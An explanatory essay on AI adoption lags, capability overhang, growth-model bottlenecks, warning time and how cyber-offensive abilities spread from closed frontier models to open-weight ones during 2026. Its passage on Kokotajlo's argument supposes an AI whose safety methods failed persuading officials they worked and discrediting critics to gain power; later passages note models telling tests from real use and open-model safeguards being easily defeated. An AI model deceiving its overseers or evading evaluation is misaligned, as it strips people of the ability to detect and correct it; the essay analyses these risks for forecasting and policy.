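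### From a single lag to an S-curve

A system doesn't have its whole effect on one date. If adoption follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, L can stand for the time until half of firms use the system, and δ for the speed of adoption. The time between two systems reaching the same share f is then:

gap at share f = (T₂ − T₁) + (L₂ − L₁) + ln(f / (1 − f)) × (1/δ₂ − 1/δ₁)

The last term is zero at the halfway point, so the equation reduces to the simpler one there. In the following example, the first system arrives in year 0, reaches half of firms five years later, and takes eight years to go from 10% to 90% of firms. The second arrives in year 3, reaches half of firms four years later, and takes four years to go from 10% to 90%.

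| Share of firms | First system | Second system | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Year 1 | Year 5 | 4 |
| 50% | Year 5 | Year 7 | 2 |
| 90% | Year 9 | Year 9 | 0 |

Early adopters experience a gradual takeoff because they have four years to get used to the first system before the second arrives, while the slowest firms get both systems at once. The measured speed of an impact takeoff therefore depends on which firms are measured, even when everyone agrees about the technology.

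The example treats the two systems as separate purchases, but a firm that still hasn't adopted the first by year 7 will probably go straight to the second, so the first may never reach 90% adoption. Many firms that ignored the chatbots of 2023 will presumably start with agents. Their lag in adopting chatbots will then never end, though that won't matter much to them.

### How a fixed lag becomes a growing overhang

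A lag in years also corresponds to an amount of progress that people aren't yet using, called the capability overhang. If the best models gain 14 points a year on a capability index and a typical user is two years behind, the overhang is 28 points. If the annual gain doubles and the user stays two years behind, the overhang grows to 56 points.

If the pace of progress doubles, the overhang for users with a two-year lag grows from 28 points to 56 over two years. After the first year it is 42 points, because the lag covers one year at the old pace and one at the new. To keep it at 28, users would have to cut their lag to one year. Users who adopt only as fast as before will therefore fall further behind. If METR is right that Anthropic's pace of progress has roughly doubled, this may already be happening to the company's slower customers.

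Index points don't measure economic value, so an overhang of 56 points isn't necessarily worth twice as much as one of 28. Some of the overhang may have no practical use, for instance if the newest models are better only at mathematics that a firm doesn't need.

The overhang matters for takeoff because people can use it up quickly. If the lag is L and changes over time, then:

speed of progress in use = speed of the frontier L years ago × (1 − yearly change in L)

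With a constant lag, users advance as fast as the frontier did when it was at their level. Suppose agents learn to do most integration work, and the lag falls from two years to six months within a year. Users then go through two and a half years of progress in one year, gaining 35 points instead of 14. To them it would look like a sudden leap in AI, although the frontier had advanced steadily. Davidson describes a similar possibility, in which AI companies keep their best systems for research until progress slows and then try to deploy everything at once.

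By the same formula, a growing lag slows progress in the AI people use, and that progress stops if L grows by a year every year. The public is in this position when a company pauses new releases but keeps improving its models internally, as Anthropic is now doing.

### Lags between countries

The same arithmetic applies when the users are countries. A 2026 post from ChatGDP, an economics blog by a grantmaker who works on growth in developing countries, models a scenario in which AI greatly accelerates growth in the richest economies and poorer ones follow after a fixed lag. In the central case, the richest economies automate fully along an S-curve over 15 years and eventually grow by 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later.

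The blogger compares the economies to cyclists at the start of a descent. The leader speeds up first, so a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance. If b(t) is the extra growth that AI brings to the leading economies, the followers get b(t − D), where D is the lag. The income gap widens for as long as b is rising. When the followers finish automating, after 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag. As a quick check, if full automation adds about 15 percentage points to growth, missing it for ten years leaves income at about a quarter of what it would have been (1/1.15¹⁰).

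The lag itself comes from costs. Employers automate a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, which happens later where wages are low and machines are expensive to finance. The formula is:

D = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

For a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labor and costs halve every three years, the lag D is about ten years. In this model, faster technical progress shortens the lag because machine costs fall sooner, so a fixed ten-year lag is less certain if AI is improving very quickly.

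The scenario also requires robots to automate most physical work within 15 years, and the blogger accepts that the main conclusion is much less important if they don't. Rasmus Andersen, who commented on a draft, objected that many poor countries never completed the curve with earlier technologies. Historical data on intensity of use support him, and the blogger agrees that assuming a shared curve is probably too optimistic. If follower countries also level off at a lower intensity of use, the gap never closes.

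### Bottlenecks in growth models

A lag postpones AI's effect, but a bottleneck can keep the effect small indefinitely. Economists usually represent bottlenecks by assuming that tasks complement one another, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Stanford economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold everything else back "weak links".

In a simple version, an economy has two equally important groups of tasks with productivity a and b:

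output = 1 / (0.5/a + 0.5/b)

If both groups of tasks start with a productivity of 1, output is 1. Making the first group a hundred times as productive raises output only to 1.98, and no further improvement in that group could take output above 2. Doubling the second group's productivity as well raises output to 3.9. Jones and Tonetti built a growth model on this principle and calibrated it to the history of automation in the United States. In their model, automation makes growth accelerate, but gradually over decades, because output depends on the tasks that people still do.

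When weak links limit output, the lag for the slowest important use of AI is a better guide to impact takeoff than the average lag. Suppose AI can make every task ten times as productive, and firms adopt it for half the tasks in year 2 and the other half in year 10. If the tasks depend strongly on one another, output rises from 1 to only 1.8 in year 2, then to 10 in year 10. The average lag is six years, but about nine tenths of the gain arrives in year 10.

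Davidson's model also includes bottlenecks. He estimates that if AI automated half of all tasks, output would rise twofold to eightfold, depending on how many AI systems were available. The lower figure comes from people moving to the remaining tasks, which his model assumes they do without delay. He also offers what he calls a wild guess that unlimited AI workers doing every cognitive task would raise output only about sixfold without additional machines and equipment, but would speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. If that difference is even roughly right, bottlenecks limit the economy much more than they limit AI progress.

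Epoch AI's GATE model also connects the computing power used in training to the share of tasks AI can do, but it lets investors decide how much to spend on chips and other capital. Adjustment costs make very rapid expansion expensive, to represent the difficulty of building factories and data centers quickly. They are a poor proxy for delays such as a hospital's trials or a firm's reorganization, which take time even when money is plentiful. If those delays are important, the model probably predicts economic effects too early.

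The AI Futures Project's model concentrates on research inside a leading AI company, so a wait inside that company affects its takeoff but slow adoption by other firms doesn't. This let Lifland use it to study Anthropic's 14-day rule. He estimates that the wait delays the automation of AI research and lengthens the gap between that and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about two weeks. Leaving out the rest of the economy seems reasonable for forecasting what AI will be able to do, as long as investors keep paying, but it means the model can't predict when most workers will notice.

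### Lags that delay, stretch or hide takeoff

A lag of the same length can therefore have very different effects depending on where it occurs. In the table's starting case, AI can readily automate 20% of tasks in year 0 and all of them in year 3, and people use each ability immediately.

| Lag | AI could do 20% and 100% of tasks | AI does 20% and 100% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Years 0 and 3 | Years 0 and 3 |
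| A two-year pause before takeoff | Years 2 and 5 | Years 2 and 5 |
| Slower use of AI in AI research | Years 0 and 5 | Years 0 and 5 |
| Five years to adopt each ability | Years 0 and 3 | Years 5 and 8 |
| One year for the first tasks, eight for the last | Years 0 and 3 | Years 1 and 11 |

Delaying takeoff makes it start and end later by the same amount. A pause in training can do this if researchers make no progress in the meantime. They usually do make some, so a pause like Anthropic's delays takeoff by much less than the length of the pause.

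A lag stretches capability takeoff when it is part of the loop in which AI improves AI. By the rule of thumb for deliberate waits, if researchers always use models that are three months old and AI eventually makes research ten times as fast, the total delay is about seven months (3 × ln 10). Since the delay builds up as research accelerates, most of it lengthens takeoff instead of postponing the start. The time needed to manufacture better chips has a similar effect. If the final tasks are the hardest to hand over, lags outside the loop can stretch impact takeoff alone, as in the last row.

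A lag hides takeoff without delaying it when it affects the evidence of takeoff but not takeoff itself. If AI can do every task by year 3 but each ability takes five years to adopt, someone who watches output sees nothing unusual until year 5. The lag delays impact takeoff but only hides capability takeoff. Statistics can also hide the start of impact takeoff, as in the dip of a productivity J-curve.

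Current evidence suggests that the long lags in hospitals, courts and most offices belong mainly in the rows where AI's abilities still arrive in years 0 and 3. They would belong in the third row if AI companies came to depend on those customers to fund the next round of training. A company with plenty of investors can keep improving its models while hospitals delay adopting them, but one that has promised investors a trillion dollars of revenue can't ignore slow customers for long.

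## What lags do to warning time

People have more time to prepare for AI's dangers when the dangers themselves are slow to arrive, but less when AI's progress is slow to show up in economic statistics. In 2026, the abilities that most worried governments spread within months, while many ordinary uses of AI were still years from having a visible effect.

### A simple model

People need some of the warning time before a danger to respond to it, for instance by writing rules or repairing software:

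warning time = date of danger − date of visible sign

usable time = warning time − time needed to respond

Suppose that in year 0 AI becomes good enough to do most routine programming, and in year 3 it becomes good enough to break into well-defended computer networks. The visible sign is a change in the software industry, and securing the networks takes two years. AI improves at the same pace in every row of the table. If usable time is negative, the response comes too late.

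| Lag before the sign appears | Lag before attackers get the ability | Date of sign | Date of danger | Warning time (years) | Usable time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Year 0 | Year 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Two years | None | Year 2 | Year 3 | 1 | −1 |
| None | Two years | Year 0 | Year 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Two years | Two years | Year 2 | Year 5 | 3 | 1 |

If software firms adopt AI immediately, defenders finish a year before the danger arrives. If the firms take two years to adopt it, defenders finish a year too late, unless the danger also arrives two years later, in which case they keep their one-year lead.

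A late sign can also mislead people about how much time is left. When the software industry changes in year 2, it shows what AI could already do in year 0, so people may assume the danger is three years away when it is only one.

### Kokotajlo's argument against watching growth

In 2020 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, argued that economic growth is a poor guide both to when AI will become dangerous and to how fast takeoff is. Many forecasts nonetheless treat faster growth as the sign that AI has become important. Kokotajlo was most concerned about the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks from AI, which could happen years before any visible disaster. Faster growth and the point of no return would probably come from different AI abilities and after different lags, so anyone who expects them to arrive together has to explain why.

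Kokotajlo listed several ways in which the point of no return could come before economic growth speeds up. Speeding up the world economy takes new factories and AI that is cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day might be enough to win political power. If its developers' safety methods had failed, an AI might only need to persuade officials that the methods had worked and that a few critics were paranoid. People could also use weaker AI to persuade. For instance, a company that dismissed the risks could use its models to win the argument. Persuasion tools could damage public debate so badly that society couldn't agree on a response. Rival powers might keep their best AI research off the market, so that it never raised output. Causing a catastrophe may also be easier than speeding up growth. Kokotajlo thought dozens of actors could already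 cause a catastrophe, but none could speed up growth.

Kokotajlo also offered a historical precedent. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world growth didn't really pick up until about 1850. One reader replied that Britain's population had grown by 0.39% a year between 1500 and 1700, almost three times its earlier rate, so anyone watching the leading countries could have seen the signs. Kokotajlo agreed that growth in the leading countries is a better guide than world growth, and that the precedent supported his argument less than he had thought. But he still believed the point of no return had passed by the time the change was unmistakable.

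Another reader suggested watching the share prices of AI companies, because investors would react before output changed. Kokotajlo thought this was a much better sign than world output, though still not a great one. This sign would have worked fairly well since then, because investment in AI rose long before productivity did.

Some of his scenarios look less likely than they did in 2020. The critics an AI would have to discredit now include heads of leading AI companies, and European regulators can have a model withdrawn. He also listed only possibilities, and accepted that growth might come first. But his main point requires only that the two lags differ, and in 2026 they did. American productivity grew at about its usual rate in the year that AI models became able to find and exploit serious software flaws on their own.

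### How dangerous abilities spread

Only a few companies can build a frontier model, so a dangerous ability is limited to them at first. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why it then spreads. Chips get cheaper and algorithms get more efficient, so training a model to a given level costs less each year and more groups can afford it. They call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which the same savings let every group train a better model than before. The richest developers can therefore stay ahead even as their older abilities spread, and governments can look at their models to see early what others will soon have.

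If training costs fall by a factor of g each year, a group with budget B can afford a model that now costs C after:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

If a model costs $1 billion and costs fall fivefold a year, a group with $10 million could afford it after about 2.9 years and one with $100,000 after about 5.7. But neither has to wait that long if a richer developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download.

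Developers with less computing power can also catch up by copying the leaders. Epoch AI points out that they can reproduce published innovations and train their models on the output of better ones, as well as invent their own methods.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes rules aimed at the most advanced models from rules aimed at a fixed ability. A government can track the few enormous computing clusters that train the most advanced models, but it can't do the same for a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack the power grid, because training a model with that ability takes less computing power every year. She compares this to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium, until governments had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium.

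Toner was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who had proposed preventing the spread of such abilities by tracking chips, securing model weights and building in safeguards. She thinks trying to do this indefinitely would be invasive and ineffective. Instead, she thinks society should prepare during the "adaptation buffer", her term for the time between a frontier model gaining an ability and everyone having it. For cyberattacks, that could mean helping power and water companies improve their security, building the best models into defensive software, and planning how to recover from a major attack.

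She suggests two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay open releases, which postpones the danger, and researchers can get better at forecasting dangerous abilities, which gives earlier warning. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise recommends reducing the harm an ability does once it has spread, because limiting its spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

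Toner acknowledges that the buffer could be too short if AI advances very quickly, or if someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation better at hacking. She is much less hopeful about adapting to AI systems that themselves try to take control.

### How long the buffer lasts

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On longer simulated attacks, it matched a model from almost seven months earlier, though AISI considers this weaker evidence because there were fewer of these tests. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

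The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of a model released four months earlier, and put the gap in overall ability at about six months. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimated the gap for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. His estimate doesn't show that the gap is widening again, because his method differs from AISI's.

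For general ability, Epoch AI found that open models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its capabilities index. At the frontier's average pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would take about seven months, so four may be a little low. Four to seven months seems a reasonable range for late 2026. The same abilities take longer to reach home computers, but Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that they do so within a year. *Small models, big threats* (2026) warns that models small enough to run on home computers complicate safety rules designed around large amounts of computing power.

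All of these gaps are measured from a closed model's release. An ability that exists only in a withheld model takes longer to spread, but outsiders can use the extra time only if the company tells them about the ability.

### The cyber buffer of 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company gave access only to selected defenders, through a program called Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

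Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, at first only for selected security partners. Within weeks, anyone could download it. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic found that simple techniques defeated its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but AISI had also found little resistance in the open models it tested. The buffer had lasted about five months, or somewhat longer if, as Barry's estimate suggests, GLM-5.3 is not quite as capable as Mythos Preview.

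It is still unclear whether five months was enough. In early autumn, Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had been open from the start. More than a month after the release of GLM-5.3, he saw little public evidence of greater harm. A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people called "Black October" followed, along with reports that emergency responders were overstretched. In a follow-up, *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence because defenders who find and report flaws also add to the total, and nobody knows how much worse the autumn would have been without the head start.

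Responding to the flaws also took longer than finding them. Software makers often publish a fix before it reaches users, and attackers can study the fix to learn what was wrong. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could do this for six releases of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. Governments lost time too. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned in June that AI was only months from dramatically accelerating cyber threats. *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (Axios, 2026) reports that infighting in Washington and confusion over how to measure AI risk were slowing preparations.

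Another buffer began on November 5, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to approved customers. The model built working attacks for 948 known Linux vulnerabilities, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). If open models remain four to seven months behind, they will have similar abilities between March and June 2027. But AISI cautions that its measured gap doesn't predict whether open models will match the latest jumps in ability.

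### Why attackers wait less than hospitals

A hospital that adopts AI has to connect it to patient records, train staff, satisfy regulators and find an insurer, but a criminal who downloads a model can skip all of this. A few skilled criminals can also do a lot of damage before most criminals adopt AI. The lag for criminal use is therefore close to the time between a model's release and its first competent misuse.

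Attackers also need less reliability. A hospital can't use a system that fails nineteen times out of twenty, but an attacker may be able to. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An attacker with a 5% success rate and 100 targets has a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Failed attacks can alert defenders, but they hurt the attacker far less than mistakes hurt a hospital.

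Hospitals are often the targets of these attacks, and deployment lags also slow their response. An organization that takes years to adopt a useful AI tool will probably also take years to replace insecure computers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* cites a critic of open releases who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

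AI would probably take longer to lead to biological weapons, because an attacker would also need materials and laboratory skills. But the defenses are slower too. Toner suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against many pathogens. Some of these could take years, and in 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens. Early access may also help defenders less than it does with software. Just Security points out that AI's ability to find software flaws is almost as useful for fixing them as for exploiting them, which may not be true of other dangerous abilities.

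### Research that trails the frontier

Academic studies could reveal a danger before it appears in the economy, but many of them test models that are already behind the best available. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. For the 12,668 papers they could score, they compared the models tested with the best one publicly available at the time. The median paper was 10.45 points behind on Epoch AI's index, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

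At 14 points a year, 10.45 points is about nine months of progress. The true delay may be shorter, because only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave a testing date, and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the rest. Among 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about three months. Researchers who record such details may also be more careful to test recent models, so the typical gap is probably between three and nine months. A constant delay produces a growing gap in points when the frontier speeds up, so the growing gap doesn't prove that researchers have become slower.

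Outdated tests are most misleading when they find that AI can't do something. If an old model can help with a cyberattack, newer ones probably can too, but an old model's failure may be obsolete before the result is published. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts nevertheless draw conclusions about "AI" in general. Few papers on reasoning models disclose whether the researchers turned reasoning on. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any tests with newer models, so they can't tell how many conclusions would change.

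A government that waits for published research therefore gets its warning late. If researchers test a model three months behind the frontier and take a year to publish, the delay is fifteen months, more than twice the recent cyber buffer.

### Signs that don't depend on deployment

In the cyber case, the earliest clear public warning was a company's own disclosure. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland research center CPPPE, notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, for Mythos Preview even though it did not intend to release the model to the public. The warning therefore did not depend on firms adopting the model. AISI's tests supported it, since Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023.

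Tests are getting harder to rely on, though. METR estimates the length of the longest tasks that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. For an early version of Mythos Preview, the estimate was at least 16 hours, with a confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that this is beyond the range in which METR's method is reliable. Such a result shows that a model is very capable but reveals little about how much better the next one is. Bengio and colleagues write that models can increasingly tell tests from real use, so a dangerous ability might go undetected.

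A test can also come too late to affect a release. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on July 8, 22 days after Z.ai published it, when nobody could take back the downloaded copies. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review system doesn't seem to cover open models. For open models, the more useful warning comes from testing closed models several months earlier.

Companies decide what to disclose, and they may have reasons to exaggerate an ability or keep quiet about it. All the figures for GPT-6 Cyber come from OpenAI's own tests. Outside audits can help. METR's assessment of Anthropic gave the public a higher estimate of AI's effect on research than the company had published, though readers could not see most of the evidence. But METR needed Anthropic's permission for the assessment, and a company with more to hide could refuse.

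These signs still gave much earlier warning of cyberattacks than productivity statistics did. Their main disadvantage is that early evidence tends to be less certain. Governments therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma", in which acting too soon may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for proof may leave people unprotected.

How much evidence is needed before acting depends on how expensive or disruptive the response is. If preparing for an attack costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of damage, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of the attack is above 5%. Replacing a hospital's insecure computers is easy to justify on weak evidence, because it also protects against ordinary criminals. A ban on open models needs stronger evidence, since it would take useful tools away from everyone even if the danger never came.
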